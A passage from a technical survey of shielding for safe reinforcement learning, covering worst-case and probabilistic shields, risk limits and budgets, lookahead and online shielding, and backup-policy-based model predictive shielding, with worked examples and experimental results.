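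Replacing actions can confuse a learner. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95, the shield keeps it closed, and a reward for saving energy arrives. An agent that credits the reward to opening the valve has learned something false. The remedy is to credit the reward to the action that the shield carried out. That leaves open what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

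- The rejected action gets a penalty. The agent learns that the action is unsafe without ever causing a breach, although it may still choose the action later.
- The rejected action gets the same reward as its replacement. The agent then has no reason to avoid it, and may go on choosing it for ever and relying on the shield to correct it.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

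Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge to the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the proof still applies with a shield, because the shield and the environment together behave like another environment of the usual kind. This requires the shield to treat the same situation the same way throughout training. In general, the agent must also be able to observe the shield's state, which in the tank includes how much longer the valve must keep its setting. An agent that sees only the level and the valve's position couldn't tell why closing the valve at 50 litres sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

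Bloem and colleagues faced a related problem with the traffic lights. If the controller wrongly sets both lights to green, the shield can change the output to green for the farm road only, or to red for both. The error doesn't show which output was intended, and the rules for the next step depend on it. Their shield allows for both possibilities until later outputs show which is right. It may keep deviating from the controller for at most $k$ steps after an error. If the controller makes a second error within that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

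### What happened when agents learned with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small learning problems and on an Atari game. They computed the shields on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no breaches, and faster learning |
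| Robot on a 15×9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no breaches, and the best path in one version |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | not reported | no breaches, and the same score as without a shield |
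| Water tank | the level limits and the three-second rule | under 1 s | the best policy, reached much sooner |

The grid-world results are relevant to setting up a post-shield. On the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. With penalties, or with a single action, it learned a worse path. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and it never reached the full reward.

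These experiments are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning, but much weaker evidence that shields work outside the laboratory. The model of the grid worlds was exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator, so no problems could arise from a poor model or poor sensors.

Könighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a more demanding opponent. One drone has to deliver a package on a grid without hitting a building or a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone actually behaves. In results averaged over five training runs, the agent with a pre-shield never broke the safety rule and learned to deliver the package much faster than the agent without a shield. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions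 and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. The shielded agent had an easier problem because the shield handled the difficult part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

Pranger and Könighofer found a larger gap in a similar test. Their agent has to reach a goal on a grid without being caught by an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The shield pessimistically assumes that the opponent might go anywhere, yet the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. The unshielded agent was still getting caught when training ended.

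### When the worst case leaves no room

Such a shield treats a one-in-a-million event exactly like an everyday one, so it can block too much, as Könighofer and colleagues concede. The patrol experiment shows that a pessimistic model does not always hinder the agent, and the effect depends on how much room the agent has.

If the tank's maximum level is 99 litres, the agent has a free choice at most levels. If the maximum is 7 litres, a shield still exists, but it leaves the agent a choice only at levels 4 and 5 with the valve open. If the maximum is 6 litres, no shield exists. At level 1 with the valve closed, waiting another second may take the level below the lower limit, and opening the valve may raise it to 7, so level 1 is dangerous. At level 2, waiting may lead to level 1 and opening the valve may lead to 8, so level 2 is dangerous as well. Each higher level becomes dangerous in turn,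 followed by the states in which the valve is open, until the winning region is empty.

In practice, such a tank might run for months without overflowing, because an overflow requires three consecutive seconds of full inflow and no hot water use at the wrong moment. As with the ignition controller, a breach that the environment can force may still be unlikely.

A designer who finds the winning region empty can change one of the inputs. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement where possible. If the valve can tolerate a holding time of two seconds instead of three, the 6-litre tank has a shield again. A narrower model may also help, for example if measurements show that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second. The guarantee then depends on those measurements. The remaining option is to accept a small risk and compute the shield from probabilities. *Shields to Guarantee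 Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* is one of several recent works on how to do this without blocking almost everything.

An agent can also end up outside the winning region during a run, because someone switched the shield on too late or the environment did something the model rules out. The list of allowed actions may then be empty, and the designer needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. In that case, the software by Pranger and Könighofer automatically allows only the actions with the lowest risk of a breach. This works well if the model contains probabilities. In a pure worst-case game, every action in a dangerous state has the same value, because the environment can force a breach after any of them.

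The designer can still decide in advance which breach would do the least harm. If the tank's level reaches 99 litres while the valve has to stay open for another second, the shield can close the valve early. That breaks the three-second rule and wears the valve a little, but it does not flood the room.

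## Setting a risk limit when outcomes are uncertain

If the environment can force a breach from every state, as in the 6-litre tank, a worst-case shield cannot allow any action. With a probabilistic model, a designer can still compare actions by how likely a breach is when the agent does its best to prevent one.

### The lowest achievable risk

The usual choice is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In a model of the delivery drone, flying north might take it one cell north with a probability of 95%, and the wind might carry it northeast the other 5% of the time.

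Let $r_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$, and let $r_h(s,a)$ be the same probability if the agent takes action $a$ first. With no steps left, $r_0(s)$ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. For $h \ge 1$,

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; r_{h-1}(s'), \qquad r_h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\ \min_a r_h(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

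The recursion works backwards from the unsafe states, like the computation of the winning region. That computation marked a state as dangerous if every action had some reply that led to danger. The recursion replaces "every action" with a minimum over actions and "some reply" with a weighted average over replies. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

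For the drone in cell 4A, next to the buildings, flying east with one step left ends in a collision for certain, while flying north does so only if the wind interferes, so $r_1(4A) = 5\%$. Now take the drone one cell back, in 3A, with two steps left, and suppose that cells 3B and 4B are safe for the last step. Flying east leads to 4A with a probability of 95% and to 4B otherwise, so its risk is

$$0.95 \cdot 5\% + 0.05 \cdot 0\% = 4.75\%.$$

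Flying north carries no risk. The worst-case shield blocks flying east from 3A, but a shield that tolerates a 5% risk allows it.

### Why the horizon has to end

Suppose that a rotor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, whatever the controller does. The lowest achievable risk is then 0.2% over 20 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. Over an endless horizon, the risk is 100% in every state, so any limit below 100% would rule out every action. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the risk over a fixed number of steps. They suggest basing that number on the mission time, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

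A drone with 30 minutes of battery that moves every ten seconds has a horizon of 180 steps. Over that time the rotor alone brings the risk to 1.8%, so a limit of 1% is impossible to meet, and a limit of 3% leaves only about 1.2 percentage points for wind and buildings. Computing the starting state's risk before choosing a limit is useful because no shield can reduce the risk below that level.

An endless horizon works for tasks in which the agent can reach a state where nothing more can go wrong, as a drone does when it lands. Designers also shorten the horizon to save computation, but a shorter horizon can leave out dangers further ahead.

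### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit $\varepsilon$ allows an action if $r_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$. This is the rule that Könighofer and colleagues use. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one instead. For a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r_h(s,a').$$

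A higher factor $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. The table compares this limit with an absolute limit of 5%.

| Risk of the safest action | Risk of the action the agent wants | Relative limit, $\delta = 0.5$ | Absolute limit, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ |
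|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | allowed | allowed |
| 1% | 4% | blocked | allowed |
| 40% | 80% | allowed | blocked, and so is the safest action |
| 0% | 0.1% | blocked | allowed |

Jansen and colleagues chose the relative limit because of states like the one in the third row, where every action is risky. An absolute limit blocks every action there, while a relative limit always allows the safest one. But the relative limit lets the agent pick an action that fails four times out of five. The shield allows the risk to double in both the first and third rows, although doubling adds one percentage point in the first and forty in the third.

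The fourth row shows a more common problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested shields on four tasks in which some policy avoids all risk. The relative shield allowed no risky choice in any of them, whatever the factor, because the minimum risk was zero and so was any multiple of it.

Some relative limits multiply the probability of staying safe instead of the risk, which gives quite different results. In an example from Cano Córdoba, the factor is 0.6 and the best action has a 75% chance of staying safe, so the shield allows actions with only a 45% chance. If the best action were perfectly safe, the same factor would allow a 40% risk. A designer who adopts someone else's relative threshold should check which of the two probabilities it multiplies.

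An absolute limit is easier to justify to a regulator or a customer. Its main weakness is that sometimes no action meets it, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) fixes this by falling back on the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) is slightly more permissive and allows every action whose risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of the lowest. In the third row, a margin of two percentage points lets the agent choose among actions with a risk of up to 42% and still blocks the 80% action.

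### What agents do with a small allowance

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative shield on Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps. They first learned from observation how the ghosts move, then left the dots out of the safety model because they don't affect whether Pac-Man gets caught. This cut the model for one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

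Könighofer and colleagues show the effect of the limit in another test with their delivery drone, with wind instead of a second drone. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and at every move there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. They trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with absolute limits of 0, 3% and 5%.

| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
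|---|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest gap, with a relatively high risk of collision | lower than with a limit of 3% or 5% |
| limit of 5% or 3% | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | highest, and learned fastest |
| limit of 0 | all the way round the building | lower, because the route is longest |

Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training. The agent learned better with a small allowance than with either extreme. The small allowance kept the passage between the buildings open but ruled out the routes that often ended in a crash, so the agent had fewer routes to explore.

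### How small risks add up

A limit of 3% does not mean that at most 3% of flights end in a crash. The number $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards, and nothing obliges the agent to do so. At the next step the shield calculates afresh and may allow another 3%. If the agent takes an independent 3% risk at each of 20 steps, the probability of a crash is

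$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible choices afterwards instead of the best. That rule gives a guarantee, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action.

Könighofer and colleagues use a small example to explain the designer's options. An agent chooses between actions $A$ and $B$ at each of four steps, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state must not exceed 10%. $A$ is harmless and $B$ leads to an unsafe state one time in ten, so the agent can choose $B$ only once without exceeding the limit. The designer must decide whether the shield should allow $B$ at the second step.

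- *Yes, always.* The agent can still meet the limit by choosing $A$ from then on. But the same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent may choose $B$ four times and fail in 34% of runs.
- *Only if the agent has not chosen $B$ before.* This respects the limit. Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they hold a past risk against the agent even when it turned out well.
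- *Never.* This works here, but in other models it can block every action although a safe policy exists.

They choose the first rule. Worst-case shields follow it too, since they allow any action after which the agent can still stay safe. Recent shields often do the same. Brorholt and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable, and so do Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

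Whether a shield should count past risks that turned out well depends on what the limit is for. A drone that has survived a risk is in the same position as one that has just arrived in the same cell, and there seems little reason to give them different rules. But an operator who has promised that at most 10% of flights will fail expects no more than 100 failures in 1,000 flights, and there could be 344 if the shield ignores past risks. To keep a promise about whole flights, the shield has to count the risks already taken.

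### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A worst-case shield guarantees safety and never interferes with an agent that would be safe without it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that does both.

The proof uses only five states. For example, a gust could carry the drone into the left or the right street with equal probability. Each street has a slow, safe route and a short cut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. An agent that takes the short cut in only one street, whether left or right, crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always crashes.

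Suppose the drone is in the left street and the agent wants to take the short cut. If the shield blocks the short cut, it interferes with the agent that is reckless only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the short cut on the right, which interferes with the agent that is reckless only there. The limit applies to both streets together, but the shield has information only about the street the drone is in.

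Heck and colleagues therefore give up some permissiveness. Their shield starts by allowing no avoidable risk. After each run, it reviews the risky choices that the agent proposed and permits a choice in future runs if even an agent that took as much risk as the shield allowed would then stay within the limit. The shield must wait until the run is over to update, because otherwise it could permit the short cut in whichever street the drone happened to enter, and the drone would always crash.

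They compared this shield with one that has no memory and allows any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest. The agents in the table pursue reward and ignore safety. Each entry gives the probability of a breach over a whole run, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | No avoidable risk | Per-step shield | Shield with whole-run guarantee |
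|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |

The per-step shield either did nothing or blocked almost as much as a shield that tolerates no risk. In the power-management task, it exceeded the risk limit by a factor of almost 48. The new shield met the limit every time, but it gave the agent little extra freedom when the limit was strict.

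### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a limit for the whole run by making the agent manage a budget. The budget starts at the limit $p$ and becomes part of the state. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$ with budget $q$, it also declares a budget $b(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

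$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad b(s') \ge r(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

where $r(s')$ is the lowest achievable risk over the rest of the run. The agent may also randomise between actions, as long as the average stays within the budget.

The two conditions together guarantee that at most a fraction $p$ of runs reach an unsafe state. The first keeps the average budget over all possible runs from rising above $p$. The second requires a run that reaches an unsafe state to have a budget of 1 there, because the risk of an unsafe state is 1. If more than a fraction $p$ of runs reached one, the average budget would exceed $p$.

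Suppose that the limit is 10% and that a risky action fails 4% of the time. The agent takes it and survives. Its budget is now

$$\frac{10\% - 4\%}{96\%} = 6.25\%.$$

After surviving a second time, it has 2.3% left, which is too little for a third attempt. It may still toss a weighted coin and take the action with a probability of 59%, which brings the risk of the whole run to exactly 10%.

The budget also avoids the problem of the two streets. Before the gust comes, the agent has to divide its 50% between them. It can declare a budget of 100% for one street and 0% for the other, which gives the shield the information it lacked. However, the learning algorithm then has to produce these declarations as well as actions, and learn in a larger set of states.

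In tests, agents with a budget stayed within the limit throughout training. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, 1,000 steps per game and a limit of 1%. Most agents learned slightly more slowly than they did without a shield. The delay was much longer in a task where the direct route led through lava and the agent had to find a way around it.

The method needs the true transition probabilities, at least for the part of the model that matters for safety, whereas a worst-case shield needs only a list of what can happen. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model because it trains a neural network to estimate the lowest achievable cost. Its guarantee is weaker, since it limits only the expected cost, and only up to the error of that estimate.

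*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guarantee for the whole run but replaces each probability with a range estimated from samples. The risk must stay within the budget even for the worst values in those ranges. In the experiments, the ranges contained all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and the resulting shields met the limit. Shields that treated the sampled frequencies as exact often exceeded it when there were few samples.

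## Looking ahead a limited number of steps

Computing a worst-case or probabilistic shield covers every state in the model, which can take too much time or memory when the model is large. A shield can instead search only the next few steps from each state the agent reaches. Control theorists call a supervisor that works this way a limited-lookahead supervisor. It needs far less computation than a full solution, but some runs will still be undecided when the lookahead ends, and the designer has to choose whether to count them as safe.

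### Computing the shield between decisions

Many agents have nothing to decide most of the time. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the end. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) use that time to compute the shield for the next decision, a method they call online shielding.

While the robot is in the corridor, a program builds a small Markov decision process. It contains every state that the robot and the other moving agents could be in when the robot reaches the next junction, and everything that could happen in the $h$ steps after that. For each option at the junction, the program computes the lowest achievable risk of a breach within those steps, so the shield's list of blocked options is ready when the robot arrives. If another agent commits to a route before then, the program can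 drop the alternatives and update the risks.

They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or cut off its opponent, and chooses a direction only at crossings. In the journal version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, they timed 200 shield computations at each of several horizons.

| Steps of lookahead after the next crossing | Computing time |
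|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 s every time |
| 20 | under 1 s on average, about 3 s at worst |
| close to 30 | over 10 s on average, minutes at worst |

The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly depends on the snakes' length, even though longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a map of similar size with a horizon of only ten steps.

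With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, against 54 for an agent trained without a shield. A later experiment with neural networks tested the effect of removing the shield. The agents in the table had a reward that encouraged cutting off the other snake, and each played 1,000 games after training.

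| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield | 698 | 906 |
| shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The agents trained with a shield were worse at avoiding collisions on their own, because the shield had always done it for them. Penalizing blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty comes several steps before the crash it is meant to prevent.

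Online shielding has no upper limit on its computing time, so the robot may reach the junction before the result is ready. It is therefore suitable only for agents that can safely wait, as a robot in a corridor usually can, and not for aeroplanes. If a danger lies beyond the horizon, the agent may also enter a situation where every option is risky. As a rule of thumb, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. This ensures that the program follows each option to the next decision point, but the agent may still have no safe option there.

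### Trying out moves in an emulator

Online shielding still needs a model of how the other agents behave. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) does without one for games from the Atari 2600 console. Researchers run these games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The rules of each game are hard to extract from its machine code, but a shield can run the emulator forward, check the result and return to the earlier state. Chance affects only how a game starts, so the shield doesn't have to allow for it when looking ahead.

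They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others apply to only one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. They checked six agents trained with some of the best methods available. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for all six agents. Even agents with high scores failed to take simple precautions. The full version of the paper reports that every agent let the gun overheat, though pausing fire for a moment would have prevented it.

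The shield allows an action if at least one continuation stays safe for the next $H$ steps, and picks the allowed action that the agent rates highest. With 18 possible actions, the shield may have to try 5,832 sequences for $H = 3$ and about 1.9 million for $H = 5$. It rarely needs that many, because it first simulates the agent's choices and looks for alternatives only if those choices lead to a violation.

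With three steps of lookahead, the shield made all six agents satisfy every "shallow" property, meaning one where a safe way out always exists no more than ten frames before a breach. Many harder properties were still violated with five steps. In the full version, which counts 43 properties, one of the older agents violated 26 of them from every starting position, and the agent with the best safety record violated 21. One property in *Bowling* requires the player to hit at least one pin. When the ball misses, the throw that caused it is hundreds of frames in the past, much too far back for a search whose computation multiplies with each step.

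If no continuation is safe, this shield lets the agent take any action. This is harmless in a game, but a real machine would need a fallback.

### How far is far enough

The car at the cliff shows exactly how a short lookahead fails. Suppose its shield looks two seconds ahead, and lets the driver carry on as long as some sequence of actions keeps the car on solid ground for that long. At 35 metres from the edge and 20 m/s, full braking for two seconds covers

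$$20 \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5 \cdot 2^2 = 30 \text{ m}.$$

The check passes because the car is still five metres short of the edge when the lookahead ends. But the car is still moving at 10 m/s at that point, and it needed 40 metres to stop from where the lookahead began. If the driver holds a steady 20 m/s, every check passes until the car is 30 metres from the edge. The shield brakes only then, and the car goes over the edge at 10 m/s. The table gives the result for other horizons, ignoring the short gap between checks.

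| Lookahead | Distance at which the shield brakes | Speed at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 |

At this speed, looking further than four seconds ahead gains nothing. At 40 m/s the shield would need eight seconds.

In general, the horizon must cover the longest delay between losing the last way out and the visible breach, if the agent does all it can to put the breach off. This can be written in terms of the backward computation of the winning region. Let $D$ be the set of unsafe and dangerous states, and let $\tau(s)$ be the smallest number of steps within which the environment can force a breach from state $s$. A search that looks $H$ steps beyond the proposed action blocks the same actions as the exact shield if

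$$H \ge \max_{s \in D} \tau(s).$$

The right-hand side is the number of rounds in which the backward computation adds new states. There were two such rounds for the water tank, so its shield has to look two seconds beyond the action, or three seconds in all.

Computing this number requires solving the whole game, which the search was supposed to avoid, so designers have to get it from knowledge of the system. For a car, it is the time it takes to stop from top speed. Some systems have no useful limit. LaValle's aeroplane, for example, can keep flying through its cave of winding corridors long after it has lost any chance of getting out. Even a modest limit can be too much for an exhaustive search. If the car's driver chooses between accelerating, coasting and braking ten times a second, there are $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, possible sequences in four seconds.

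### Making the penalty large enough

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$. Under this assumption, a planner that has a perfect model and looks $H^*$ steps ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones.

They don't use the assumption to block actions, but to work out how severe a penalty has to be for the agent to learn to avoid these states. In their training model, an unsafe state is a trap in which the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every step for ever. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. A safe action allows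 the agent to earn at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*} < r_{\min}, \quad\text{so}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if a breach follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it may take 100 steps, and 151 if it may take 500. A penalty that works for quick breaches can be far too small for slow ones, because the agent discounts later penalties more heavily.

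The result extends to an uncertain model if the model is conservative and the agent plans for the worst next state the model allows. The agent then chooses a safe action in any state where one has a worst-case value at least as high as that of earning $r_{\min}$ forever. In states unlike those in its data, the model has to allow for so many possible next states that there may be no such action.

Thomas, Luo and Ma tested the idea on four simulated robots that had to run without falling over or, in one case, without hitting their head on the ground. With a learned model and ten steps of lookahead, their agent earned at least as much reward as agents trained with other safe-learning methods and committed far fewer violations, though it did not avoid them all. The theorem doesn't cover the version they tested, because they did not know $H^*$ for these robots and they planned for the average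 prediction, having found that planning for the worst one discouraged exploration. They also could not choose a very long horizon to be safe, because each step of a learned model's prediction builds on the errors of the previous step.

### Keeping a way back

A shield can avoid the problem of the long horizon by asking for a different kind of evidence. A bounded search allows an action unless it finds that a breach is unavoidable within the horizon. *Model predictive shielding* allows an action only if it finds a way back to safety. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes that the designer has a backup policy and an invariant set, a set of safe states in which the backup policy can keep the system for ever. For a car, the backup policy could be full braking and the invariant set could be all states in which the car is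 standing still on solid ground. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. Simulate the action that the agent proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, carry out the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

A state is recoverable if the simulation in step 2 succeeds from it. A run that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the recoverable states, because either the agent's action leads to another recoverable state or the shield follows the backup policy, which is already on a path that ends in the invariant set. This argument works however the agent chooses its actions, but it requires an exact model without randomness.

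The check follows a single path, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to $N$ instead of exponentially. For the car at 20 m/s, with ten checks a second, it gives the same result as the exact calculation, and the shield brakes at the first check where the car is nearer than 42 metres.

If the horizon is too short, this shield fails safely. When the simulation covers only two seconds, a simulated car going 20 m/s hasn't stopped by the end, so the check fails wherever the car is. The shield never lets a car that starts from a standstill exceed 10 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop in two seconds. With the same horizon, the bounded search let the car go over the cliff, because it counts a run as safe if it is still undecided when the lookahead ends. The backup check counts such a run as unsafe, so Bastani can cut the simulation off whenever time runs out and treat it as failed.

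The backup policy can have two parts. One holds the system near a resting point, such as a drone hovering or a robot standing upright, and the designer has to prove that it works. The other brings the system back to such a point. Bastani trains this second part by reinforcement learning, which is acceptable because the shield uses it only after simulating it successfully.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that must move right while balancing a pole, with a limit of about nine degrees on the pole's tilt and $N = 100$. The agent had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe at that length even without a shield. On runs of 1,000 steps, the agent was almost never within the limit without the shield, but the shield kept the pole within it throughout. With only the holding part of the backup policy, the cart was just as safe but hardly moved, because the shield never let it leave the invariant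 set. The proof does not strictly apply to this test, since Bastani computed the set using a close approximation of the cart's equations of motion.

### What a poor backup policy costs

Every recoverable state is in the winning region, but the region can also contain states that are not recoverable. The shield blocks any action that leads to a state from which only a better backup policy could keep the system safe. If the car's backup policy brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop, so the shield intervenes at 82 metres instead of 42. If the policy can only brake, the shield stops the car even in front of obstacles it could have driven round. The shield also replaces a blocked action with the backup policy's choice, whereas an online shield lets the agent pick any action that is safe enough, as *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* points out.

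*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary shield's backup policy can stop an agent from learning its task. In the paper's hardest test, the agent had to reach a goal inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. When the agent tried to pass through the first opening, the backup policy pushed it back out. By the end of training, most agents with the ordinary shield still couldn't get past the first wall.

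Their dynamic version uses the same test for when to intervene, but a planner then searches up to five steps ahead for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward, considering only sequences in which every state is recoverable. The planner also counts the agent's own estimate of the reward after the fifth step. The shield carries out the first action of the best plan, or the backup policy's action if the planner finds no plan. A short planning horizon can therefore reduce reward but not safety, because the backup policy is available at every step.

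Banerjee and colleagues compared the ordinary and dynamic shields on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the hardest task, where the agent can accelerate in any direction, the ordinary shield intervened 240 times per episode and the dynamic one 24 times, and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. In the easiest of the eight, the average return was the same with both shields. The reported averages over all eight are 124.1 interventions for the ordinary shield and 24.7 for the dynamic one, but the results for the individual tasks average 90 and 21, which fits the 76% reduction also reported. After training, returns were 29% higher with the dynamic shield. Three methods that used penalties or constraints during training did not achieve a positive average return in any of the eight tasks, because the agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

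The planner took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel eight metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time greatly. The dynamic version needs a perfect model without randomness, as the original did.

When the environment is random, a single successful simulation no longer proves that the backup policy will work. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an early extension that estimated the chance of recovery from many random simulations. This takes a lot of computation when the permitted risk is small. To be 95% confident that the backup policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a shield must run about 30,000 simulations without a failure, then do so again at the next step.

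*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the simulations with a formula for how uncertain each prediction is. Because small risks add up, the method divides the risk limit for the whole run among its steps. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield allows an action only if the chance that the backup policy fails afterwards is at most 0.001%. As in the version without randomness, the number of steps $N$ in the check affects how restrictive the shield is and how long the check takes, but not the safety proof. The designer still has to supply a backup policy and its invariant set.

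Other methods train the backup policy as well as the agent. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) does this inside a learned model of the game, and uses a network to estimate safety costs beyond the lookahead. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy for the task and another purely for safety, and allow an action if switching to the safety policy afterwards would keep the risk of a breach low enough. They prove that the safest possible backup policy can keep the risk below a given limit from the largest set of states. A half-trained backup policy therefore makes the shield stricter than necessary, if the shield's estimate of the risk is correct. With exact transition probabilities, the limit holds from the first training run, as long as the backup policy is safe enough at the start. When the shield must estimate the probabilities from data,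 it checks only a limited number of steps ahead, and the guarantee becomes statistical.

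## What errors in the environment model do, and how to catch them

Every guarantee so far, whether from a winning region or a backup policy, holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that safety proofs about a model in general cover the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. Since every model simplifies, a designer has to know which errors are dangerous and how to detect them in time.

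### Missing and surplus behaviour

Let $W(M)$ be the winning region that a designer computes from a model $M$. If the designer adds a behaviour to the model, the environment has one more way to force a breach, so the region can only shrink:

$$M \subseteq M' \;\Rightarrow\; W(M') \subseteq W(M).$$

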